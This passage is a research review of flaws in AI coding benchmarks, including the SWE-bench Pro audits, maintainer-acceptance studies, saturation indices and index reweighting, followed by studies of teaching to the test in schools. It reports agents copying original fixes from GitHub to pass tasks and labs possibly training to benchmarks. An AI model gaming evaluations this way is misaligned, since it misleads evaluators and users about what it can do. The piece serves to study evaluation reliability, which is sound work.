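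In July, OpenAI published its own audit of Pro, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which reported that the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then examined each one several times, and a researcher made the final decision, which left 200 tasks counted as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each suspicious task, and their reviews put the count at 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI retracted its recommendation of Pro and didn't name a replacement.

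Some faults were tiny. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specify one space but whose hidden test requires two.

### How a score can exceed the share of sound tasks

If 27.4 to 34.1% of the tasks were broken, only 65.9 to 72.6% were sound. Yet the best score was 80.3%.

Some of these "broken" tasks reject correct patches, while others accept incomplete ones and so raise scores. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a task of the second kind, in which the tests for a new storage feature check only what happens when something goes wrong, so a version that never stores or retrieves anything passes.

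OpenAI's figures limit how much weak tests can explain. Suppose a system solves every sound task and also passes every task whose main fault is weak tests:

| | Agents and a researcher | Five engineers per task |
|---|---|---|
| Sound tasks | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Tasks whose main fault is weak tests | 4.1% | 9.4% |
| Highest score from these two groups | 76.7% | 75.3% |

The best system still scored 4 to 5 points more than this. Unless the reviewers wrongly flagged some sound tasks, it must have passed at least 26 to 37 tasks that had overly strict tests or vague or misleading instructions.

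Systems can pass some of these tasks by guessing well. Dan and colleagues looked at 27 tasks whose instructions engineers had repaired. Before the repair, every system they tried had failed 18 of them, but at least one had passed each of the other nine. This agrees with the 31% success rate on Verified's flagged tasks.

Copying could explain even more. In one run that Dan and colleagues describe, a leading model copied the original fix from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The 114 lost tasks are worth 15.6 points, far more than the gap that needs explaining. Dan and colleagues also cite another repair of the benchmark, in which blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 of its failures into passes.

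Not every model copied this much. When Dan and colleagues let Claude Opus 5 use the network, it contacted code-hosting sites in only 5% of its runs. It's also unclear which developer-reported scores had benefited from copying. The problem was known before OpenAI's audit. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety explains that it hid each project's history and blocked GitHub because agents could otherwise find existing fixes. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis removed Pro from its coding index in June for the same reason.

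CAIS also found that scores depended heavily on the software a model uses to read files and run commands. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini solved 38.3% of the tasks with a plain command line and 50.7% with OpenAI's own coding tool. The model was the same in both cases, but the difference in scores is larger than many differences between competing models.

### Scale AI's repaired version

Scale AI and Reflection AI published a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro in October. Dan and colleagues, who built the repaired version, don't dispute that the original had serious faults. They repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed 89, about twice as many as OpenAI had called broken. The count is higher partly because 223 of the repairs changed only the files used for grading.

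The engineers kept the tests and corrected the instructions, adding anything a test required that the instructions hadn't stated. A second engineer, who hadn't seen the task before, then had to solve it using only the corrected instructions. The researchers also cut models off from the internet during each task and graded every patch in a clean copy of the project.

On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4%, failing four, and the weakest of 11 systems scored 87.2%. Opus 5's lead of 0.3 points over Claude Fable 5.1 is well within the noise. Correcting the answer key of GSM8K, the school mathematics test, had revealed a real gap between two models, but correcting Pro showed that the best systems had almost nothing left to solve. The models may also have memorized some of the fixes in training, since every fix was public before their release, and blocking internet access doesn't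 remove what they learned.

Dan and colleagues argue that the repaired benchmark is still useful for comparing weaker or cheaper models, and for checking that a new version of a product isn't worse than the last. They also picked out 51 hard tasks, on which scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%, but even these don't separate the top four systems.

### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

Passing tests shows that code does what the tests check, but a software project's developers also have to maintain the code afterwards. For *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the research organisation METR asked four maintainers, the people who look after a project's code, to review patches for three of the projects in Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the hidden tests. They were not told who or what had written each patch, and they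 decided whether they would merge it, meaning accept it into the project.

Maintainers don't always agree, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, which turns 34% into 50%. After this correction, the models' acceptance rates were still an average of 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores, with a standard error of 2.7. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

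Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or didn't solve the issue, even though every test had passed. So the gap reflects both errors the tests missed and qualities they were never meant to check.

METR assumed that maintainers would also reject any patch that failed the tests. In a small check, maintainers accepted such a patch on only one of 27 issues. A patch can fix a bug and still not be good enough to merge, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with the evidence that Verified's tests reject many working patches.

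The agents had one attempt at each patch, whereas a human programmer would normally revise after getting comments. METR says better instructions might remove many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the measured gap may be out of date. METR also found weak evidence that the gap was growing by 9.6 points a year. For models that were the best available at release, the estimate was 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, so that growth could easily be due to chance.

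A merge isn't proof of good work either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 AI-written fixes that projects had accepted to make their programs more efficient. Only 18 delivered the improvement, and three made the program slower.

These studies measure what the tests leave out. Because the studies examine patches, they can't show whether developers had come to equate passing the tests with good code.

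### Training for SWE-bench

In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model for SWE-bench makes it better at programming. They studied seven public models whose makers had trained them on examples of agents resolving issues. This training had raised the models' scores on Verified by 13 to 33 points.

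The researchers, mostly from the software company JetBrains, wrote three new tests based on Django, which supplies 46% of the tasks in Verified. A model had to write a missing function, complete a half-written one, or find and repair a broken one. They added LiveCodeBench, a test of self-contained programming puzzles. The table shows how many points the five larger models gained or lost compared with the same models before the training:

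| Model | Verified | Write | Complete | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

On the four other tests, the seven models' results got worse in 18 of 28 cases and better in 10. Many of the changes are small enough to be due to chance, but none resembles the gains on Verified. Six of the seven models became slightly better at writing functions, and six became worse at repairing them. The decline in repair is surprising because SWE-bench tests bug fixing.

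Contamination can't be the main explanation for a lower score on another test. The lower score looks like a result of training on the task, which includes searching a project, running commands and following a particular routine. Shibaev and colleagues tested the models without those tools, which may have hidden some of what they had learned. Two of the seven models also sometimes ignored the required answer format. All seven are small models trained for a narrow purpose, so the result doesn't carry over to leading models, whose developers report gains on many kinds of test.

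Shibaev and colleagues list five projects of this kind that reported only SWE-bench results, and they object to the common habit of treating such scores as "coding capability". Reporting only SWE-bench could be a sign of narrowed judgement. But they also point to page limits and the cost of running more tests, and a team can report one number without believing that it covers everything.

### FrontierCode and the maintainer's standard

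Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark based on whether a project's maintainers would merge a patch (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). More than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks for projects they look after, spending over 40 hours on each. They also listed blockers, the requirements a patch must meet before they would merge it. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total that includes points for qualities such as readability.

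The grading goes beyond ordinary tests. Any tests the model writes must fail on the old code, to show that they can detect the problem. Other checks limit which files a patch may change and how large the changes may be. A language model judges quality against the maintainer's written criteria. On complex tasks, a language model can also adjust the tests to fit the names a patch uses, so a working solution to the Pylint task wouldn't fail because its function has a different name.

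In one task, a model has to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. For a warning of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the others directly. The user sees the same text. But if a programmer later changes where the function sends warnings, the first line will be separated from the rest, so Claude's code can't be accepted until the whole message goes through the function.

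When the benchmark came out in June, Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest.

This approach resembles a fault that OpenAI found in Verified, since the instructions don't specify how to handle a long warning. Cognition could argue that a good programmer can work this out from the task and the code, whereas nobody could have worked out the name `get_annotation`. How much a programmer should be expected to work out is a matter of judgement. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged, so one maintainer's blockers may exclude work that another would accept. Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, which also makes it hard for outsiders to check its claim of 81% fewer grading errors than Pro.

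Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has larger tasks and more blockers than version 1.1. Some require a model to fix a bug everywhere it occurs, even if the instructions mention only one place. Eight models that scored between 43.9% and 54.6% on version 1.1 scored between 17.7% and 45.5% on version 2.0, with Claude Opus 5.5 at the top and GPT-6 Astra less than three points behind. The wider spread is most useful for separating the middle of the field from the leaders. The order also changed, and the model SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth.

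### Coding benchmarks at the end of 2026

New coding benchmarks in November adopted several of these ideas. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) has 100 tasks written by working engineers, with partial credit and blockers based on what a maintainer would refuse. Many tasks include deliberately lazy or dishonest patches that the grader has to catch. The top two models, Claude Opus 5.5 at 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 63.7%, scored far below the maximum but too close together to separate statistically. Pigott chose tasks that were hard for current models, so the scores don't measure the share of real work the models can do.

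Other researchers focus on maintaining benchmarks. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes how the maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, audited its tasks and released fixes for the faulty ones as a new version. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) wants every leaderboard to publish its audit results, its checks for leaks, any hidden requirements and a second score on the cleaner tasks. With that information, a buyer could have seen that a score of 80% on Pro was higher than the share of sound tasks.

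Judging the finished product can also show differences that separate tests miss. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) describes the benchmark that the coding company Replit uses to choose its models. Agents build 17 web products through 241 successive requests, and another agent then tests each product as a user would, following 544 plans in all. The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the plans, but at most 65% of their products worked completely. With an average of 32 plans per product, even a 2% failure rate would leave about half the products with at least one failure if the failures were independent. But the gap is closing quickly. Over three releases of one model family, the share of the public products that worked completely on the first attempt rose from 3% to 53%.

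## Sixty language-model benchmarks and one rebuilt index

The two SWE-bench tests show how particular benchmarks stop working, but not how common the problem is. Akhtar and colleagues studied the problem more generally in 60 text benchmarks. They found that 29 were highly saturated and that hiding the test questions made no measurable difference, though both results are weaker than they sound.

### How the survey counts saturation

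The researchers read 61 reports on models that major developers released between January 2022 and November 2025. They mostly chose benchmarks that appeared in at least five of these reports and had a reasonably current leaderboard, then added others to cover more languages and formats. A team of 23 recorded each benchmark's age, size, format, known faults and other properties.

For each benchmark, they compared the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

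R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, where SE = √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / m),

and turned the result into a saturation index:

S = e^(−R²).

The index S is close to 1 when the gap is tiny compared with the noise, and it falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark highly saturated if S is at least 0.7. Twenty-nine benchmarks met that threshold, and 14 of them reached 0.9.

For m in the standard error formula, the survey uses the square root of the number of questions, n, instead of the usual n. Its benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with m = n the largest would have such small standard errors that they would hardly ever look saturated.

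Suppose the best model scores 80% and the fifth best 77% on 500 questions. The survey calculates the standard error as if the test had only about 22 questions, the square root of 500. The standard error of the gap is then 12.3 points, R is 0.24 and S is 0.94, which counts as very high saturation. If the calculation used all 500 questions, the standard error would be 2.6 points, R would be 1.16 and S would be 0.26, which is low on the survey's scale.

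The same thing happens to the five benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues use as examples. Recalculating the index with every question counted gives the last column:

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth (points) | Index in the survey | Index with the full sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
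| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

Using the full sample multiplies R² by √n. A benchmark with a survey index between 0.7 and 0.9 could then stay above 0.7 only if it had 11 questions or fewer, but even the smallest in the survey have a few dozen. All 15 benchmarks in that range would therefore fall below 0.7, and at most 14 of the 60 would still count as highly saturated.

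Akhtar and colleagues tested how much this choice affected their results. When they used the full sample, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same one of five saturation bands. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The survey therefore shows fairly reliably which benchmarks are more saturated than others, but gives a poor estimate of how many are saturated.

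The full sample doesn't give the right count either. The top five models on MATH-500 score between 98.2% and 99.2%, so few people would deny that it's saturated, yet its full-sample index is only 0.14. It misses the 0.7 cutoff because an index that high requires a gap of less than 0.6 standard errors. The gap on MATH-500 is 1.4 standard errors, which an ordinary significance test would still treat as possible luck because it is below 1.96.

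The small effective sample makes the survey more likely to call a benchmark highly saturated, the strict cutoff makes it less likely, and the two effects cancel at about 116 questions. On larger benchmarks, the survey can report high saturation where an ordinary test would find a statistically significant difference. With 10,000 questions and a best score of 80%, it calls a benchmark highly saturated if the fifth-ranked model is within 3.5 points of the first, although a gap of 1.1 points would be significant. A paired comparison would usually detect even smaller gaps.

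The index also doesn't distinguish saturation from stagnation, because it uses the best score so far as the ceiling. LiveBench has the highest index in the table, but its leading models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe LiveBench as stagnant, so the 29 probably include other benchmarks that the models are far from solving.

### Age, size and secrecy

In a regression that included all the properties, age and test size predicted saturation most consistently. The effect of size is partly built into the index, because a larger test has a smaller standard error and therefore a lower S for the same gap.

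The evidence that older benchmarks are more saturated is also modest. About 43% of the benchmarks released in the previous two years were highly saturated, compared with about 55% of those older than five years, and the trend was not statistically significant. The survey may understate the effect of age. Developers stop reporting benchmarks that no longer separate their models, so some of the most saturated old tests may have had no current leaderboard and been left out of the sample.

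Private benchmarks resisted saturation no better than public ones, and Akhtar and colleagues' conference slides list "private test sets" among the things that don't prevent it. But the study compared 56 public benchmarks with only four private ones. About half of all the benchmarks were highly saturated, so even if privacy had no effect, there would be about a 7% chance that all four private ones would escape high saturation. That result would still have missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

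Saturation is also the wrong measure of whether keeping test questions secret works. Secrecy makes contamination harder, but models can still become good enough to answer the questions. If every model scores 98% on a private benchmark, the scores no longer distinguish the models, but they are better evidence of skill than the same scores on a public test.

The effects of several other apparent safeguards were hard to separate from the effect of age. Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks with documented faults were more saturated, but about 20 months older. Asking for free answers instead of multiple choice made no clear difference. Among benchmarks of similar age, those written by experts did look more durable, and some, such as the puzzle test ARC-AGI, had continued to distinguish between models for years.

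### What a pass mark throws away

A benchmark can also become worse at telling models apart because of its scoring rule, even when its tasks could still reveal differences between them. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) studied this in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* by rescoring published results from eight benchmarks for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps. Most agent benchmarks record only whether each attempt passed.

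The researchers sorted the top ten systems on each leaderboard into tiers, starting a new tier when a system was significantly worse than the best system in the current tier. In September 2024, the top ten on SWE-bench Verified spanned 19.2 points and formed three tiers. Two years later, the top ten spanned 3.6 points and formed one tier. Each of these ten solved 76 to 80% of the tasks, but between them they solved 91%, so each failed some tasks that another solved.

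ALE-Bench shows more directly how a pass mark creates ties. It consists of 40 programming contests in which a solution earns a score and can usually be improved. On the official scores, the top ten models form three tiers. Dong and colleagues rescored the same attempts by recording only whether each one matched the median human contestant. Five models passed 39 of the 40 problems, and the top ten formed a single tier. Nearly half of all attempts had beaten the median human, but the pass/fail scores didn't show by how much.

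Partial credit for attempts below the mark didn't break the tie, whereas extra credit above it restored the three tiers. (With only 40 problems, the researchers consider two tiers well established.)

Raising the pass mark helps separate the best newer models but leaves most older ones tied. When Dong and colleagues set the mark at the contest winner's score, the top ten of the 95 models released since the start of 2026 split into two tiers, but 89% of the 46 older models scored zero on every problem. A mark chosen to separate the older models put the newer top ten back into a single tier. Item response theory predicts this trade-off for a single pass/fail item. With six marks on each problem, the newer top ten formed three tiers again.

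The researchers propose a continuous score instead:

s = log(J / J₀) / log(J₁ / J₀).

Here J is the system's result, J₀ is a weak baseline and J₁ is a strong reference, such as an expert's solution. Negative scores become 0, scores above 3 become 3, and a solution that fails the basic validity checks gets 0. Suppose the task is to speed up a program and the expert doubles its speed. A system that makes it 1.4 times as fast gets about 0.5, one that matches the expert gets 1, and one that makes it four times as fast gets 2. Each further doubling adds one point, up to the maximum of 3 at eight times the original speed.

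Without the logarithm, a few tasks with very large results can determine the ranking. On ALE-Bench, the top 5% of tasks accounted for 79% of a linear score but only 11% of the logarithmic one.

Graded scoring didn't help everywhere:

| Benchmark | Attempts that beat the reference | Tiers with a pass mark | Tiers with graded scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench, programming contests | 48% | 1 | 3 |
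| AlgoTune, faster numerical code | 71% | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency, faster software projects | 36% | 4 | 4 |
| MLE-bench, machine-learning contests | 11% | 4 | 3 |

The graded score separated more systems than the pass mark did on ALE-Bench and AlgoTune, where many attempts had already passed the reference. On MLE-bench, the pass mark still worked well, and a few extreme results made the graded score noisier.

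Some existing tests already measure a suitable quantity but don't report it. One task in Terminal-Bench 2.0 asks an agent to speed up a database query. The test times the new query but reports only whether the time is below a limit. Dong and colleagues found 18 such tasks among the 89 and ran four models on 13 of them, changing the tests only to print the measurement. On passes alone, Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro were tied. On a task about optimising an investment portfolio, all three passed every time, but the median speedup was 10.9-fold for Opus and 1.3-fold for the other two.

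The evidence for a different overall ranking was much weaker. With three attempts per task, only one of the tied pairs, Opus and Gemini, differed significantly on these measurements, and that difference was not significant when only passing attempts were counted.

Many useful tasks have no such quantity. The researchers found none in samples of 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 30 from the computer-use benchmark OSWorld-Verified, and 20 from τ²-bench. A graded score also assumes that more of the measured quantity is better. If a query already runs in a hundredth of a second, the user may care more about readable code than another tenfold speedup, and a team that chose models by speed alone would not learn this from its scores.

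### A model that fell from fourth to ninth

Some evaluators respond to saturation by replacing the tests. Artificial Analysis publishes the Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several benchmarks that many people use to rank AI models. Version 4.2, announced in September, dropped GPQA Diamond, a science exam, which Artificial Analysis considered saturated. It also doubled the weight of private tests to 40%, partly to prevent gaming (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In version 5, released in October, benchmarks with hidden questions or answers rose to 60% of the index's weight (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

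The change lowered the ranking of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a new model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the model scored 55 on the last release of version 4, which put it fourth, 3 points behind the leader. On version 5, it fell to ninth with a score of 46, which was 12 points behind Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis described this as a wider gap between the leader and open-weight models, which anyone can download, although Moonshot had not yet released Kimi's weights.

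Pearl (2026), in *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated*, linked the new private tests to efforts to curb "benchmaxxing", or preparing models on old test questions found online. But Pearl also quoted the physicist Stephen Hsu, who believed American models were ahead in maths and science because Chinese labs had not prioritised these subjects.

Version 5 also changed the tests themselves, dropping three benchmarks, adding two and revising three others. More private testing alone could have widened Kimi's total gap from 3 points to 12 only if Kimi trailed the leader by 30 points on the private tests and beat it by 15 on the public ones. This calculation assumes that private tests still had 40% of the weight just before version 5 and that Kimi's average gap on each kind of test stayed the same.

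Its results on version 5 rule this out. The announcement and the Artificial Analysis methodology give enough detail to work out where much of the gap came from:

| Test in version 5 | Questions or answers hidden? | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Points of the total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | No | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond | No | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 |
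| FrontierCode 2.0 | Yes | 15% | 46% | 28% or less | 2.7 or more |
| CritPt v2, hard problems | Yes | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 |

(The FrontierCode figure for Kimi is an inference, because Artificial Analysis names another model as the best open-weight one on that test, with 28%.)

Two public tests therefore account for nearly 7 of the 12 points. If Kimi's earlier score had come mainly from memorised public questions, it should have kept more of its advantage on these tests. Kimi trailed the leader by the most on HLE-Diamond, a revised selection from Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions have been public since 2025. Terminal-Bench-Science and CritPt both test scientific work, so Hsu's explanation is consistent with much of the gap.

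Part of the increase also comes from version 5 spreading scores further apart. Artificial Analysis reports that the gap between Claude Sonnet 5.5's lowest and highest effort settings grew from 20 points to 29, and GPT-6.1 Sol's grew from 10 to 20. Gaming is unlikely to widen the gap between two settings of the same model. Stretching a 3-point gap by the same factors would give 4 to 6 points, so Kimi still lost more than the new scale explains.

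An earlier Moonshot model had also done well on hidden questions. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) ranked it second on AA-Briefcase, a fully private test of office work, with a rating of 1543 against 1574 for Claude Fable 5. AA-Briefcase wasn't part of the index until September. This result makes it less likely that Moonshot's models did well mainly because of leaked questions, though it doesn't rule this out for K3.1 Pro.

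Training on the task remains a plausible explanation. K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public test in both versions of the index, but did much worse on the new Terminal-Bench-Science. This pattern could come from a lab that had trained its model for the kinds of task in the old index, or from one that was better at software than at science. Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that raising scores is easier than knowing which scores to raise. Moonshot may have improved the abilities that the old index tested and neglected others that the new one added.

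The changed tests are more likely than leaked questions to be the main cause of Kimi's fall. A better check for leaks would compare a model's scores on public and private questions of the same kind. Artificial Analysis has published a sample of questions from AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge, and calibrated the sample to match the private set. If a later model scored much higher on the public sample than on the private set, that would be stronger evidence of contamination than a lower place on a new index.

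### A search for gaming across benchmarks

Ho and colleagues looked for gaming across many models and developers. They put models and benchmarks on one scale by applying the formula from item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single items. Because many models have been tested on several of the same benchmarks, the researchers can estimate every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty together, and compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

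To look for gaming, the researchers divided benchmarks into two groups. Nine were "optimized-for", meaning at least one leading lab had publicly reported a score on them, and ten were not. They used only benchmarks created in 2024 or later so that the groups would be about equally difficult. They then estimated each model's capability separately from each group. If labs had trained for the benchmarks they report, or published only flattering results, their models should look more capable on the first group.

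The models did look slightly more capable there, by an average of 0.12 units. The best models were improving by 0.55 units a year, so this is worth about two and a half months of progress. (Ho and colleagues describe it as a sixth of a year, but 0.12 divided by 0.55 is more than a fifth.)

To see whether luck could explain the difference, Ho and colleagues repeatedly split the benchmarks into two groups at random and measured the gap each time. The two groups needed a benchmark in common to put them on the same scale, so the researchers repeated the procedure with different choices of that benchmark. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22. Random splits quite often produced gaps as large as the real one, so the researchers found no statistically significant evidence of gaming.

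With only 19 benchmarks, though, the test could easily have missed gaming worth several months of frontier progress. If a gap of 0.12 has a p-value of 0.22 and the gaps expected by chance are roughly normally distributed, their standard deviation is about 0.10 to 0.16 units, depending on whether the test counts gaps in both directions or only one. A real effect would then have to be about 0.27 to 0.39 units, or six to eight months of progress at the frontier, for the test to detect it 80% of the time.

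The way Ho and colleagues divided the benchmarks also makes gaming harder to find. A lab may practise for a type of task without reporting every benchmark that uses it, which would raise scores in both groups. The result is an average over many models, so other developers' results would dilute the effect of one developer's gaming. The researchers also avoided collecting data on models heavily optimised for a particular benchmark, such as the many agents built for SWE-bench Verified. This makes sense for measuring general capability, but it leaves out some of the most likely cases of gaming.

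The same method shows how models can differ without gaming. Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a photograph was taken. Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. If an index replaced a geography test with a coding test, Claude would rise and Gemini would fall, even if neither developer had seen the questions.

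## School tests and management experiments: how people come to serve the measure

Researchers in education and accounting have studied for decades how relying on scores affects people, which benchmark scores alone don't show. They have studied schools whose staff must answer for their pupils' scores and run experiments in which people play managers.

### A school district goes back to its old test

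Cannell, a critic of US school testing, reported in 1988 that almost every state claimed above-average results. People called this the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional town where all the children are above average. *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) investigated how much of such success was specific to the tests.

The researchers studied third-graders (aged about eight or nine) in a large, poor urban district that published every school's median score. Until 1986 the district used a commercial multiple-choice test, which they call Test C. It then switched to a similar one, Test B. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C again, to 840 pupils in 36 schools.

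The table shows the median school's score in grade equivalents. A score of 3.7 is average for the spring of third grade, and each tenth is about one month of schooling.

| | Test C, 1986 | Test B, 1987 | Test B, 1990 | Test C again, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.25 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Reading | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

Mathematics scores fell by about half a school year when the district switched tests, and had recovered by 1990. The fall proves little by itself, because the publisher had set Test B's national average more recently and the newer standard was harder. Scores may have recovered because pupils learned more mathematics, or because teachers learned what Test B covers.

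Giving Test C again in 1990 helps to separate these explanations. The test and its scoring standard were the same as in 1986, but schools were no longer preparing pupils for it. If the recovery on Test B had come from better knowledge of mathematics, the 1990 pupils should have done at least as well on Test C as the 1986 pupils, but they scored about four months lower. This doesn't prove that they knew less, since preparation for Test C had presumably inflated the 1986 scores.

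Koretz and colleagues also rescored the 1990 results on Test C against a newer national average, close in date to Test B's. The median school then scored 3.7, six months below its Test B result. It had also scored 3.7 on Test B three years earlier, in that test's first year. Getting the same score on two unfamiliar tests suggests that most of the six-month climb was specific to Test B. The comparison is rough because the tests differ in other ways.

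The gap varied widely between schools. Five of the 36 scored at least a year lower in mathematics on Test C than on Test B, and one scored more than three years lower. In the top school on Test B, the median third-grader had a grade equivalent of 8.4, while no school's median on Test C was above 5.1. Part of this difference comes from Test B's scale, which stretches out high scores.

### Effort, leaked questions and harder formats

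Pupils may not try hard on a test that doesn't count. To check for this, the researchers gave some pupils a parallel form of Test B, with different questions of the same kind, a few weeks after the official test. The typical mathematics score was at the 78th national percentile both times, and reading and vocabulary scores changed by at most two percentile points.

This result also bears on whether deliberate cheating by educators contributed to the effect. Phelps, in *Source of Lake Wobegon*, criticises researchers who deny that it did, and objects that Koretz's district and tests are unidentified. Outsiders can't check them because Koretz and colleagues promised confidentiality. Districts feared the political risk, and one pulled out weeks before testing.

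But if staff had leaked the questions or altered the answer sheets, pupils should have done worse on the parallel form. Having just taken a similar test may have helped them and hidden some of that loss. To hide all of it, though, the practice would have had to be worth about as much as the gap between Tests B and C. Among the roughly 750 pupils who took both, the typical mathematics score was at the 67th percentile on Test B and the 51st on Test C. (The parallel form went to only about 136 pupils, who were stronger than the rest.)

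In AI benchmark terms, the parallel form is a fresh test and Test C is an audit test. The score held on the parallel form and fell on Test C, as expected from training on the task.

A different multiple-choice test might still suit these pupils less well for some unrelated reason, so the researchers wrote another test with the same content as Test B but different kinds of question, some of them open-ended. Because such questions are harder, they first gave both tests to pupils in two other districts that did not use Test B for accountability, to find which scores on the two tests were equivalent. After this adjustment, pupils in the original district still scored 15 percentile points lower in mathematics on the new test than on Test B, and 7 points lower in reading.

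Changes in the school population don't explain the decline on Test C either. Scores tended to fall somewhat more in schools where minority enrolment grew, but average minority enrolment hardly changed.

The evidence for reading is weaker. The reading score on Test B rose by only a month between 1987 and 1990, and there was little or no gap between Tests B and C. On the newer scale, the median school did slightly better on Test C. The open-ended test did show a gap in reading, so some of the score was probably still specific to Test B.

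These findings come from one grade in one district, and Koretz and colleagues called them preliminary. They inferred from the scores that teachers were concentrating on content specific to Test B. The scores can't show whether the teachers thought this was good teaching.

### What schools teach when they know the test

*The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology by a member of Koretz's team, describes earlier studies which found that when tests covered only simple skills, teachers spent no time helping pupils with more demanding kinds of thinking.

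A predictable test can also narrow teaching. In *"Teaching to the Test" in the NCLB Era*, Jennings and Bearak (2014) examined individual questions from state tests under No Child Left Behind (NCLB), a 2002 US law that penalised schools for low scores. Pupils did better on questions about skills that had made up more of the test in earlier years. Jennings and Bearak take this as a sign that teachers aimed their lessons at those skills. But states may also test most heavily the skills that schools would stress anyway, which would produce some of the same pattern.

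An invented example shows how a predictable test can mislead. Suppose a curriculum has 50 skills, and ten of them supply 60% of the test's points. At first, pupils answer 60% of questions correctly on every skill. Teachers then move time to the ten, where success rises to 80%, and on the other 40 it falls to 50%. The test score becomes

0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 50 = 68%,

a gain of eight points. But the average over the 50 skills is

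(10 × 80 + 40 × 50) / 50 = 56%,

a loss of four. New questions written to the same plan would confirm the gain, because they would concentrate on the same ten skills.

The remedy is therefore to draw questions unpredictably from the whole curriculum. AI developers who reuse a frozen benchmark do the opposite, since they know which skills it will test and often the exact questions.

Pressure from tests can also produce real learning. Under No Child Left Behind, pupils in schools at moderate risk of missing their targets did slightly better (by 0.07 standard deviations) on low-stakes reading exams than pupils in comparable schools that were safe. Teachers' effort may be one reason, since untenured teachers of the tested subjects in at-risk schools reported working longer hours. Supporters of such testing also argue that teaching to a test is good if teachers teach the broad skills it covers.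 Koretz's district failed that standard in mathematics, but its results don't show that every school would.

A teacher who drops a topic because it won't be tested may regret it and know exactly what pupils are missing, so narrower teaching doesn't show that the teacher's judgement has narrowed. To find out whether people lose sight of the goal, researchers have to examine what people believe, or what they choose when nothing forces them.

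### Acting as if the measure were the goal

Accounting researchers call this surrogation. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) introduced the term in *Lost in Translation* for managers who act as though a measure were the thing it stands for. For example, a company that wants satisfied customers may track a survey score. A manager who surrogates will choose whatever raises the score, even when it does little for customers.

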